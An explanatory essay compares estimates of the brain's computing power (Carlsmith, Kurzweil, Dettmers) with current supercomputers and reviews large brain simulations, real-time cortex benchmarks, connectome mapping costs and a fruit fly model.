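The most thorough attempt to put a number on the brain is by Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts. He measured capacity in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (basic arithmetic on numbers in a form of scientific notation) that a computer performs each second. He considered four methods:

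- model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance at tasks, and count the operations;
- scale up from a part of the brain whose function computers can already approximate, as Kurzweil did;
- work out the most computing that the brain's energy supply could support, given the physical minimum for erasing a bit of information;
- use the rate at which information moves around the brain.

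Carlsmith gives most weight to estimates based on modelling the brain's mechanisms, which suggest that 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s is enough. He is warier of scaling up from parts such as the retina, partly because the retina may differ from the rest of the brain. He thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that a computer needs more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s at under 10%.

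It is easier to show that some amount of computing would suffice than to show that nothing less would, since there may be ways to perform a task that take less computing than the brain's way. Carlsmith also sets aside the bottlenecks in memory and in the links between processors. Memory limited the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who couldn't store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths in his model, so his computer had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith also warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low estimates.

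AI Impacts measured communication directly, by estimating how many signals cross synapses each second:

$$(1.8 \text{ to } 3.2) \times 10^{14} \text{ synapses} \times (0.1 \text{ to } 2) \text{ spikes per second} \approx (0.18 \text{ to } 6.4) \times 10^{14}$$

Kurzweil's count of synaptic events, before he multiplies by 1,000, is 2 × 10<sup>16</sup>. He starts with slightly fewer connections than AI Impacts does, so his count is higher only because he uses a higher firing rate. He uses the maximum rate at which a connection could act, whereas AI Impacts uses an estimate of neurons' average firing rate.

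In 2014 Sequoia, a computer in California, had the best score on a standard communication benchmark. It traversed 2.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> connections per second in a large random network, just inside AI Impacts' range for the brain. The comparison is rough because each node in the benchmark has about 32 links, while each neuron has thousands, though AI Impacts doubts that this matters much. The count also leaves out any communication inside neurons.

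### Dettmers's 10<sup>21</sup>

Dettmers (2015), a deep-learning researcher, arrived at a far higher figure in a long blog post. He put the brain at about 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second and called that a lower bound. He stresses dendrites, the branching fibres that carry incoming signals to a neuron's cell body. Dendrites can produce spikes of their own, and Dettmers argues that this makes one neuron comparable to a whole artificial network of the kind that recognises images. His total works out as

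$$(8.6 \times 10^{10}) \times 200 \times (10^{4} \times 5) \times (250 \times 5) \approx 1.1 \times 10^{21}$$

The first two terms are the number of neurons and the updates per second. The brackets after them contain the numbers of synapses and dendrite branches per neuron, each multiplied by five, the number of recent moments whose signals still have an effect.

Dettmers says that Kurzweil's estimate relies on outdated neuroscience and counts only firing neurons and the size of their synapses. This criticism is a bit unfair when applied to the 10<sup>19</sup> figure, which already allows 1,000 calculations per synaptic event for complications such as dendrites. Dettmers's total is about 50 times larger than Kurzweil's corresponding product (100 times after rounding), mostly because Dettmers assumes ten times as many synapses per neuron. His post is also inconsistent about the number of synapses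 in the adult brain, which it gives as about 10 trillion although his multiplication implies 860 trillion.

A critic who replied in 2021 objected to multiplying synapses by branches, because that means doing a separate calculation for every pairing of the two, although most synapses aren't on the branch in question. A simulation could instead add up the effects of the synapses on each branch, then combine the branches. That takes about 10,000 + 250 calculations instead of 10,000 × 250, or roughly 240 times fewer. The computer also doesn't need to revisit every pair of recent moments. It can keep a running summary of the past, as the voltage does in the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which removes another factor of 25. Most synapses are also idle at any given moment, and skipping them saves perhaps a factor of ten. The critic put the combined saving at a factor of about 50,000, but asked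 readers not to treat the remainder as a new estimate, and deferred to Carlsmith for that.

I find this convincing as an objection to the calculation, but it doesn't answer Dettmers's further point that his estimate left out a lot of biology, including changes in gene activity and signalling between proteins. Kurzweil thinks most of a neuron's complexity is there to keep the cell alive. Dettmers replies, in effect, that evolution would have heavily optimised an organ that uses so much energy, so engineers shouldn't expect to do the same work with much less. Multiplying estimates together can't settle this disagreement. But Dettmers's claim is also about how the brain does things, and AI systems now beat experts at some intellectual tasks on hardware far below 10<sup>21</sup>, so the figure isn't a minimum, at least for those tasks.

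Dettmers concluded that a singularity was unlikely this century. By his count, the fastest supercomputer of the time was 21 doublings in computing power short of matching a brain. Supercomputers would close the gap in 2037 if their power doubled about once a year, in 2053 if it doubled every 1.8 years, and in 2078 if it doubled every three years. He favoured the 2078 estimate because the links between processors improve slowly and transistors were approaching the size of a few atoms.

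Kurzweil could accept the 10<sup>21</sup> figure with little change to his forecast. It is 100,000 times his working figure, which by his own reckoning would delay the singularity by eight to 15 years. He and Dettmers disagree mainly about whether computing will keep improving as fast as Kurzweil expects. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers (2025) again bases his case on the physical limits of computation.

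### Has hardware already passed the test?

On several of these estimates, it has. The American supercomputer Frontier can perform about 1.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> floating-point operations per second. AI companies also run clusters of more than 100,000 chips. If each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, which is typical for the less precise arithmetic that AI uses, 100,000 of them could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second.

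| Estimate for the brain | Operations per second | Frontier | 100,000 AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, probably enough for its abilities | 10<sup>15</sup> | 1,700 times over | 100,000 times over |
| Kurzweil, enough for its abilities | 10<sup>16</sup> | 170 times over | 10,000 times over |
| Kurzweil, copying every synaptic event | 10<sup>19</sup> | 6 times short | 10 times over |
| Dettmers, lower bound | 10<sup>21</sup> | 600 times short | 10 times short |

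Rathi (2022), in *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, concluded that computers had met Kurzweil's hardware condition by 2021, when Japan's Fugaku ran at 4.9 × 10<sup>17</sup> calculations per second. Fugaku was fast enough by Kurzweil's estimate for a machine with a brain's abilities, but about 20 times too slow by his estimate for copying a brain.

Headline capacity does overstate computers' practical performance. Tianhe-2, the fastest machine when Dettmers was writing, performed only 5.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second on a benchmark that requires a lot of communication, below even Carlsmith's figure. Kurzweil was also too optimistic about price. In 2020 Carlsmith listed a data-centre chip that performed about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s for about $10,000. At that rate, 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s would have cost $1 million, a thousand times Kurzweil's forecast for that year,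 although cheaper chips were available.

AI Impacts quotes Kurzweil as saying that computing capacity is "necessary but not sufficient" and that understanding the "software of intelligence" is even more critical. He expected the software to arrive in time because the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were doubling every year, and working models soon followed. The neuroscientist David Linden objects that the data may grow exponentially while understanding grows only linearly. Dettmers is closer to Kurzweil, since he says that knowledge of neuroscience doubles about once a year. If so, Kurzweil's figures for the brain were badly out of date by 2015, but his hopes for the software look more reasonable.

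AI developers produce much of their software by training, which takes far more computing than running the result. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that took about 10<sup>19</sup> operations to train, a billion times the roughly 10<sup>10</sup> it needs to classify one picture. A computer powerful enough to run a mind could therefore be much too weak to train one. A brain emulation would not need this training, but only if the scan captured what the brain had already learned.

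## How fast do brain simulations run today?

Several teams have simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain, but the fastest published speed for these simulations is 65 times slower than real time. A much smaller model, of the cortex under one square millimetre of surface, has run 20 times faster than real time. Large simulations are slowed mainly by moving spikes between processors and fetching synapses from memory, and less by arithmetic.

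### Networks the size of a human brain

Lu, Zeng and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,012 GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations at once (*Digital Twin Brain*, 2023). They started from scans of team member Jianfeng Feng and divided his brain into cubes 3 millimetres across. The scans determined how many neurons each cube contained and how likely any two cubes were to be connected. The program then chose individual connections at random within those limits.

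Simulating one second of brain time took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, 78.8 seconds at 15 times and 118.8 seconds at 30. The computing time less than doubled even though the firing rate more than quadrupled. A straight line through the first and last figures implies that even a silent network would have needed about 49 seconds, because the computer has to update every neuron at every step whether or not it fires.

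| Year | Network and machine | Neurons | Synapses | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | IBM's network on Sequoia | about 530 billion | over 100 trillion | 1,542 |
| 2013 | random network on K | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | about 2,400 |
| 2019 | cat-sized cerebellum on Shoubu | 1 billion | not stated | 0.78 |
| 2023 | Fudan's human brain model on 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 |
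| 2025 | macaque visual cortex on 32 GPUs | 4.1 million | 24 billion | about 15 |
| 2025 | mouse cortex on Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | 32 |
| 2026 | CerebroSim's human brain model on LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | unknown |

These factors aren't directly comparable. K advanced its model in steps of 0.1 milliseconds and the Fudan cluster in steps of 1 millisecond, so K had ten times as many steps to get through for each second of brain time. A step took K about 0.24 seconds and the Fudan cluster 0.065 seconds. By that measure the newer machine was less than four times as fast, although its network had 50 times as many neurons. (In their survey of earlier work, Lu and colleagues give slightly larger figures for K, 1.86 billion neurons and 2,481 seconds.)

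Speed also depends on the number of synapses, or inputs, per neuron. The Fudan model has 1,000 inputs per neuron in the cortex, about a tenth of the real number, and 100 in the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons. In the team's tests on a smaller network, adding inputs slowed the simulation.

The mouse run had only 9 million neurons, but they were "biophysical" ones, far more detailed than the single-voltage neurons in most large simulations. Fugaku, K's successor, ran them on 145,728 of its nodes (the separate computers that make up a supercomputer). IBM's neurons, by contrast, were those of TrueNorth, a brain-inspired chip the company was developing. An earlier run of the same IBM program, with 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses, was 388 times slower than real time.

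The cat-sized cerebellum may be the most surprising entry, because its simulation ran a billion neurons slightly faster than real time in 2019. The cerebellum is unusually easy to simulate because its wiring repeats in a regular pattern and its neurons have on average only about 85 synapses each. Even so, a simulation on K of a human-sized cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons and finer time steps, ran 416 times slower than real time.

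### The two largest recent projects

*CerebroSim*, from September 2026, has the most synapses of any network in the table that has as many neurons as a human brain. A team at Sun Yat-sen University ran it on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, using 11.2 million processor cores. The main phase took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds of computing in tests on increasingly large networks. The paper doesn't give the length of brain activity simulated in each test, so the real-time factor can't be calculated. It would be about 290 if each test simulated ten seconds of activity, and about 29 if each simulated 100 seconds.

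Futurism's *Computer Brain* reported that researchers at Jülich in Germany, led by the physicist Markus Diesmann, also planned to use the supercomputer JUPITER to simulate a network of 20 billion neurons, about as many as in the human cortex. Futurism wrote that the team had already shown that such a network could run on the machine.

That overstates what the group had published. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025), which Diesmann co-authored, the 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses are a projection. The largest network the team ran had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. For larger sizes, four processes each built only their own share of the network, without simulating any activity. The team used this to measure how much memory the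 full network would need and how long it would take to build. Their projection for JUPITER therefore covers only whether a cortex-sized network would fit, and doesn't include a speed. The full run doesn't seem to have taken place yet, since no report of it has appeared.

### The race to simulate a square millimetre of cortex

The best record of how simulation speed has improved comes from a much smaller model. Tobias Potjans and Diesmann published this square-millimetre model in 2014. Its roughly 80,000 neurons form four layers, each with an excitatory group and an inhibitory group.

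This size matters because neurons in a smaller network can keep their natural number of inputs only if an unnaturally large share of all possible pairs is connected. Modellers could therefore never be sure which of their results came from shrinking the network. The 2014 model removed that doubt, but it took several minutes to simulate one second of brain time. Teams using very different kinds of hardware began competing to reduce that time.

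Senk and colleagues collected the results up to 2023. The table shows the main ones, plus two later entries from *NeuroRing* (Al Hafiz and Podobas, 2026). An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture.

| Year | Hardware | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | original model | several minutes per second |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker | 20 |
| 2018 | cluster of 12 nodes | 2.5 |
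| 2018 | one GPU | 1.8 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker | 1 |
| 2021 | one GPU | 0.7 |
| 2022 | two nodes with ordinary processors | 0.53 |
| 2022 | IBM machine with hundreds of FPGAs | 0.25 |
| 2023 | one GPU | 0.27 |
| 2023 | 35 FPGAs | 0.05 |
| 2024 | one FPGA | 0.79 |
| 2026 | two FPGAs | 0.83 |

The first machine to reach real time was SpiNNaker, a University of Manchester computer with many small, low-power processors, designed to run neurons at the brain's speed. When researchers first tried the cortex model on it in 2018, they had to run the model 20 times slower than real time because they had divided the neurons badly among the processors. A year later, SpiNNaker reached real time with the same kind of chips and better software.

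The later results don't suggest that a factor of 1 is a special point. In 2021, one GPU simulation came close with a factor of 1.055 and another ran faster than real time. Simulations on ordinary processors did the same in 2022. Senk and colleagues describe the progress as steep but continuous, except for a jump to 0.05 in 2023, which was already well beyond real time and came from a new design for connecting FPGAs. They suggest that the goal of reaching real time may have motivated some of the publications, but no team found that further improvements became easier once its simulation ran faster than real time.

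The 2023 result was still the fastest in Al Hafiz and Podobas's April 2026 comparison. Their own system is much slower, but they wanted it to use little power and be easy for other researchers to adapt.

An experimental machine called BrainScaleS is far faster than any of these. Each of its neurons is a physical circuit whose voltage changes in the same way as the model neuron's, but about 10,000 times faster than in the brain, so no processor has to work through the neurons in turn. Senk and colleagues left the machine out of their comparison because the full cortex model doesn't yet fit on it, but a reduced version has run on it.

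The benchmark is also somewhat easier than it looks. To count as correct, a simulation has to match the original model's statistics on how often neurons in each layer fire, how irregularly they fire, and how strongly their firing is correlated. Senk and colleagues point out that a mathematical theory of average activity can reproduce some of these statistics without simulating individual neurons. The statistics also barely change if all the synapses from one group of neurons to another have the same strength. A programmer can therefore store one number instead of millions, which greatly reduces memory traffic but rules out plasticity.

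The real-time factor also leaves out the time spent preparing a simulation. Golosio and colleagues needed 686 seconds to build their model of the macaque's visual cortex with an older method and 55 seconds with a new one. Simulating one second of its activity took about 15 seconds.

### Why are large networks slower?

The macaque model illustrates this with 32 connected patches of cortex, each similar to the square-millimetre model and each running on its own GPU. It has a factor of about 15, whereas in 2018 one GPU of the same type ran the square-millimetre model with a factor of 1.8. Some of the difference arises because the macaque patches have on average two and a half times as many synapses as the square-millimetre model. The two tests also used different software. But a GPU running a single patch does not have to wait for other GPUs, and Golosio and colleagues identify the exchange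 of spikes between nodes as the main bottleneck in large networks of simple neurons.

Before a processor can finish a time step, it must receive the spikes due in that step from neurons on other processors, so all the processors move at the pace of the slowest. The brain's uneven wiring makes this worse. In the Fudan model, the cube with the most outgoing connections has up to 35 times as many as the cube with the fewest, so some processors are overloaded while others wait. Lu and colleagues wrote an algorithm that puts strongly connected neurons on the same GPU and evens out the traffic between GPUs. They also tested an artificial brain in which each cube connected to only two neighbours. It ran much faster than the version with realistic wiring, although both had the same number of neurons and the same number of inputs per neuron.

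Spikes are also hard to send efficiently over a supercomputer's network, which works best with packets of several thousand bytes. The average message in CerebroSim is 357 bytes, and sending such messages one at a time would use only about 4% of a link's capacity. Each of the program's processes sends spikes to about 19,000 others on average.

The CerebroSim team's solution relies on the time spikes take to travel along nerve fibres in real brains. In the model, this delay averages about 76 time steps, so most spikes don't have to arrive immediately. The program sends the urgent ones first and the rest in the background while the processors are calculating, and it bundles messages going the same way. This made the whole simulation 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as with standard communication software.

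#### Fetching synapses from memory

When a spike arrives, the processor has to look up which neurons it affects, how strongly and after what delay. Al Hafiz and Podobas's system uses 8 bytes per synapse. At that size, 100 trillion synapses would fill 800 terabytes. If each synapse carried seven spikes a second, a real-time simulation would have to read 5.6 petabytes (5,600 terabytes) a second.

In theory, LineShine could do that. The nodes that ran CerebroSim have about 1,200 terabytes of fast memory, which can deliver roughly 147 petabytes a second. But the target neurons are scattered through memory in no useful order, and the processor does very little arithmetic on each synapse it fetches. Processors are fast when they can read long blocks of data and do a lot of work on each one, which is rarely possible in a brain simulation.

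As a result, most of the machine's arithmetic capacity goes unused. CerebroSim sustained 2.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, about 1% of its nodes' theoretical maximum. That is still more than twice the speed Kurzweil gives for a machine with the abilities of a brain.

A simulation can save memory by recomputing synapses instead of storing them. CerebroSim generates a neuron's connections with a random-number formula that always produces the same connections from the same starting number, so it can recompute them whenever the neuron fires. In tests on a small part of the brain, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22% of the original. Recomputing works only if synapses never change, because the formula can't reproduce a synapse altered by experience, which the program would have to store.

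#### Why not just add more processors?

Splitting the same network among more processors gives each of them less to do, but it doesn't reduce the time they spend communicating. In a simple model, the real-time factor on $p$ nodes is

$$q(p) = \frac{W}{p} + L$$

where $W$ is the part of the work that the nodes can share and $L$ is the part that stays the same however many there are. Al Hafiz and Podobas ran half of the square-millimetre model on one node of Dardel, a Swedish supercomputer, and then on two. The factor fell from 0.43 to 0.36. Putting these figures into the formula gives $W = 0.14$ and $L = 0.29$, so even an unlimited number of nodes would not bring the factor below 0.29. Two measurements can't show whether the formula is right, and in practice $L$ often grows as nodes are added. Better engineering can also reduce it, as the 35 FPGAs showed when they ran the full model at 0.05.

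Doubling the hardware from one board to two made Al Hafiz and Podobas's system 1.43 times as fast. That figure overstates the second board's contribution, because the two-board version also ran at a clock speed about a third higher.

Human-sized networks haven't reached this limit yet, because each processor still has so much to calculate. When the CerebroSim team increased the number of nodes from 4,608 to 18,432, its whole-brain simulation ran about 3.8 times as fast, close to the ideal of 4. With half a brain, however, eight times as many nodes made the simulation only about 5.7 times as fast, because the processors no longer had enough calculation to keep them busy while data moved between them. The whole-brain simulation would presumably run into the same problem on about twice as many nodes as the team used, which is more than LineShine has.

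Simulations meant to run far faster than the brain face much stricter limits. At 100 times real time, a computer has one microsecond to complete each 0.1-millisecond step. Senk and colleagues note that a message takes about half a microsecond to cross a modern supercomputer link, and about five microseconds to cross an older one. GPUs add a delay of at least 2.5 microseconds each time they start a new batch of work. One popular simulator starts four batches per step, so this delay alone limits it to about ten times real time.

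At 1,000 times real time, light would travel only 30 metres during a step, less than the length of many computer halls. Spikes with long delays could still arrive on time, but neurons that affect each other within a step or two would have to be simulated on nearby hardware. Senk and colleagues think 100 times real time is plausible for the square-millimetre model, if engineers build specialised hardware with more modern chips.

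### When might a human-sized network run in real time?

No team has published a date for simulating a human brain in real time that is based on measured speeds. The closest is a 2025 paper by Jun Igarashi of RIKEN, *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends in related fields*. He estimated that simulating a whole mouse brain at the level of individual cells could be feasible around 2034 and a marmoset (a small monkey) brain around 2044, with the human brain probably later than that. His estimate depends on progress in mapping cell types and connections as well as on faster computers, so it can put the human brain after 2044 even though computers already run networks with 86 billion neurons.

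A forecast based on computing alone gives an earlier date, but it is very fragile. Suppose we measure a machine's output as the number of synapses it simulates multiplied by the brain time it simulates per second of computing. By this measure, the Fudan cluster's output in 2023 was about 170 times K's in 2013, so output doubled roughly every 16 months. At that rate, the Fudan model would reach real time after about six more doublings, in about 2031.

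But K used time steps ten times finer. If we count the steps as part of the output, the improvement over the decade shrinks to a factor of 17, and bringing the Fudan model to real time with K's finer steps would take until about 2046. We can't be very confident in either date, because both rest on two runs with different machines and different networks. The 15-year gap between the dates comes entirely from whether we count the time steps, and a similar choice about the number of synapses per neuron would widen it.

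I think a network like Fudan's is more likely to reach real time near the earlier date than the later one, if someone is willing to pay for the machine. Communication delays would prevent a simulation from running 1,000 times faster than the brain, but they are much less of an obstacle in real time. A message takes about a microsecond to cross one link in LineShine, and a real-time simulation has 100 microseconds to complete each 0.1-millisecond step. A billion neurons can also run in real time when their wiring is simple enough, as in the cat-sized cerebellum.

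A network that learns will take longer to simulate. CerebroSim's synapses are fixed because its developers thought there was too little biological evidence to set rules for plasticity across a whole brain. Senk and colleagues warn that plasticity slows any model, and that even the best current simulators can't handle it in networks much larger than the square-millimetre model. At the Fudan model's best speed, simulating one day of learning would take more than two months, even if the learning itself added no computing time.

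## Would a simulation at brain speed think like a brain?

Today's simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain would almost certainly not think, even if they ran in real time. A computer picked their individual connections at random, and nobody has shown that they can do what a brain does. A faithful copy of one person's brain might well think, but building one depends mainly on data about brains, which faster computers don't provide.

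### The cat brain dispute

In November 2009 a team at IBM led by Dharmendra Modha presented a simulation with about as many neurons and synapses as a cat's cortex. It ran on 147,000 processors and won the Gordon Bell prize, an award for high-performance computing. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), Modha had to keep telling journalists that it was a "cat-SCALE simulation", not a cat brain. He had already said that it was "not as powerful as a cat's brain in terms of function" (The Kurzweil Library, *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist*, 2009).

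Henry Markram, who ran the rival Blue Brain project in Switzerland, called the work a hoax in a letter to IBM's chief technology officer. He objected that Modha had modeled each neuron as a single point, with no branches and no detailed ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through the cell membrane. eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* quotes him as saying it is "no big deal" to simulate a billion interacting points with a big enough computer.

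Modha's team had solved a hard computing problem, so the prize was reasonable, but it was a mistake to treat the network's size as a measure of its abilities. Both men's models ran much slower than real time, according to Scientific American, but a faster computer would only have produced the same activity sooner.

Markram proposed adding biological detail instead, and in a 2009 lecture he promised a simulated human brain within ten years, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. A 2024 model from Blue Brain covers 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex, with 4.2 million neurons that have branches and ion channels. The team had no wiring diagram to copy, so its software grew artificial neurons, put synapses where their branches came close together, and then removed synapses until the density matched measurements from real tissue.

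The model's activity resembles recordings from living animals. But Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a detailed model can produce similar activity with many different settings, so a match doesn't show that the mechanism is right. Markram had good reason to criticize Modha's neurons, but his own project suggests that realistic neurons aren't enough either.

### What do the largest models leave out?

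*CerebroSim* started from brain scans that divide the cortex into 18,432 small blocks. It assigned neurons to each block in proportion to its grey matter volume, or about 870,000 neurons per cortical block. A second type of scan, which tracks how water moves along nerve fibres, gave the probability of a connection between any two blocks. The program then randomly drew the individual connections and their strengths and delays.

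A scan this coarse can't record which neurons are connected. Researchers mapped one cubic millimetre of human cortex with electron microscopes and found about 150 million synapses. If a person's memories and skills depend on the pattern of their synapses, then even with accurate averages, CerebroSim doesn't contain anyone's memories.

The simulated brain also has no eyes, ears or body. Random background spikes replace all input from outside the network, and the spikes it produces don't move anything. As a demonstration, the CerebroSim team compared simulations of a normal brain and an epileptic one, and found that firing was more clustered and less stable in the epileptic one. This is a sensible use for such a model, but it doesn't test whether the network can perceive or remember anything.

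The Fudan team tested its human-sized network more ambitiously, tuning it to scans of people's brain activity as they looked at pictures and judged them. The model's simulated scan signals then correlated with the real ones at 0.75 across the cortex. After further training, its predictions of people's emotional ratings of pictures correlated with the actual ratings at 0.655, so they accounted for about 43% of the variation.

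The result is weak evidence of brain-like thought, because a network that doesn't resemble a brain might do as well after similar training. The scans also average activity across hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a model can match those averages even if the wrong neurons fire.

The human-sized cerebellum simulated on K passed a small test of function. It reproduced activity behind a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene, and its output neurons fired at rates within the range measured in animals. Reproducing this activity is closer to what a brain does than matching average firing rates at rest, but the test covered only one reflex.

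### Why leaving things out makes a simulation faster

The square-millimetre model of cortex still passes the usual accuracy tests when averages replace the strengths of individual synapses. The model has eight groups of neurons, so a computer needs to store at most 64 average strengths instead of about 300 million individual ones. According to Senk and colleagues, the IBM machine that reached a real-time factor of 0.25 also regenerated the connections instead of storing them.

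Suppose a real patch of cortex had stored a memory by strengthening some synapses and weakening others. Averaging the strengths would erase the memory, but the patch would still pass the tests. The fastest real-time factors therefore come from a benchmark that a network can pass whether or not it has learned anything.

Plasticity takes away these shortcuts. In a common rule, a synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron fires up to tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. The computer has to keep track of recent spikes on both sides of every synapse, and write new strengths to memory as well as read old ones. Small errors also matter more, because the rule responds to correlations between spikes, and the strengths it changes affect later spikes.

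### How much detail would an emulation need?

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap lists several levels of detail at which someone might copy a brain. AI Impacts (2015) quotes the roadmap's computing estimates for three of them. The last column below gives the real-time factor on a machine that performs 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, roughly the theoretical maximum of 100,000 AI chips.

| Level | What it adds | Operations per second for real time | Year the roadmap expected a supercomputer to manage it | Real-time factor at 10<sup>20</sup> |
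|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | neurons, synapses and spikes | 10<sup>18</sup> | 2019 | 0.01 |
| Electrophysiology | electrical state of the membrane | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2033 | 100 |
| Metabolome | concentrations of chemicals in the cells | 10<sup>25</sup> | 2044 | 100,000 |

Actual simulations would run slower, because no brain simulation uses a machine's full capacity. At the 1% of theoretical maximum that CerebroSim achieved, each factor in the last column would be 100 times higher. The spiking network would then barely run in real time, and one second of the most detailed model would take almost four months to simulate.

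Much of the increase comes from the neurons themselves. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron at 4 to 40 operations per millisecond of brain time. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which represents the opening and closing of ion channels, needs from a few hundred to well over a thousand. Dividing the neuron into compartments, so that different branches can have different voltages, multiplies the cost again. For 86 billion neurons with five compartments each, at 1,000 operations per compartment, the total is

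$$(8.6 \times 10^{10}) \times 5 \times 1{,}000 \times 1{,}000 \approx 4 \times 10^{17}$$

operations per second, where the last factor converts milliseconds to seconds. That excludes the synapses, which often cost more than the neurons. Following individual atoms is out of the question, because such simulations usually cover billionths of a second and an ion channel can take milliseconds to open.

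Nobody knows which level of detail is enough. Experts at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap tended to expect that a spiking network would be enough, perhaps with membrane states and some chemical concentrations added. The roadmap's estimates across all levels range from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> operations per second, so a prediction that computers will soon emulate a brain in real time depends mostly on which details it assumes can be left out.

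Zanichelli and colleagues think a large cluster may be able to emulate a human brain in real time before too long, especially if programs update synapses only when spikes arrive. But their estimates leave out long-term plasticity, neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits respond) and the brain's non-neuronal cells. They say such a model couldn't form new memories, and it would fall short of their minimum standard for an emulation.

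### From a dead brain to a working model

To map a brain's wiring, researchers preserve the brain after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The largest human sample mapped this way is the cubic millimetre of cortex mentioned above, less than a millionth of the brain. Its data filled 1.4 petabytes, and when the map was first released, people had corrected the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Photographing a whole human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes.

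A mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, is a more realistic target, and the estimated cost has fallen quickly. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 report by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, with estimates of $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for correcting errors by hand. The trust expected the work to take up to 17 years. Schons, who led the project behind the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, now thinks it could take about five years and cost $100 million.

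Most of the saving comes from automatic correction. Google's PATHFINDER program reportedly lets people check 84 times as much tissue in the same time. If that held for a whole brain, the $7–21 billion would fall to about $80–250 million. Reaching $100 million in total would also require cheaper imaging. Schons hopes this will come from expansion microscopy, which swells tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can see its synapses, and from protein "barcodes" that give neurons distinct colours. The same essay also puts the first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions, which seems a safer guess.

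A wiring diagram doesn't show how each neuron behaves. The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and researchers published its wiring in 1986, but no one has fully emulated it yet. Schons points out that a chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple neurons, so computing power can't be the reason. He blames the lack of recordings. Even the best capture only about half the worm's neurons, partly because it wriggles too much to follow. His explanation is reasonable, but it also means that the wiring alone wasn't enough to emulate the worm.

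Recording every neuron is harder still in larger brains. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can follow individual neurons only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that a complete recording of a human brain will never be possible. An emulator would have to infer a neuron's behaviour from its shape, its synapses and the molecules in it. One study of mouse cortex provides some evidence that this can work, as it found that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. Researchers hope to learn more rules like this from small animals, whose brains they can record at work and then map. A team from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus has recorded 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish, and expected to finish mapping its wiring in 2026.

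A map of dead tissue also doesn't show how the synapses would have changed. Long-term plasticity takes hours or days and depends on chemical processes that are hard to observe in a living brain. An emulation without this plasticity might still think, as people with severe amnesia do, but it couldn't learn anything that takes more than a few minutes.

The last requirement is something to perceive and something to move. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a disagreement over how good the simulated body has to be. One side argues that a generic body might change the person, because reflexes and skills are tuned to a particular set of limbs and hormones affect mood and drives. The other side argues that people who lose limbs or hear through implants remain themselves. The second argument seems stronger if the question is whether an emulation would think at all, rather than whether it would feel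 comfortable in its body.

### A fly that tastes sugar

In 2009 IEEE Spectrum wrote that nobody could yet simulate even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water. By 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues had done roughly that. Their model has more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, taken from the wiring diagram of a real fly. The neurons are simple integrate-and-fire units, and the strength of each connection depends on how many synapses it has and whether it excites or inhibits.

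The team adjusted a single number, the effect of one synapse on the receiving neuron. They set it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. With that number fixed, they activated or silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on living flies. Of the model's 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, 91% were correct.

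This is much better evidence of function than any human-sized network has produced, although the fly model is more than half a million times smaller. It is also far from a whole fly. Its neurons are silent unless stimulated, it has no plasticity, and it treats dopamine as simple excitation. Schons notes that it doesn't fly, socialise, learn or sing.

A single modern graphics chip can simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's. If matching a brain's size and speed were enough to reproduce its abilities, an artificial fly could already do everything a real one does.

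Other teams have built the body separately. One virtual fly has 65 body segments and 122 ways of moving its joints, and can follow a scent around obstacles. Its visual system is modeled on a real fly's wiring, but the rest of its control system is much simpler than a fly's brain.

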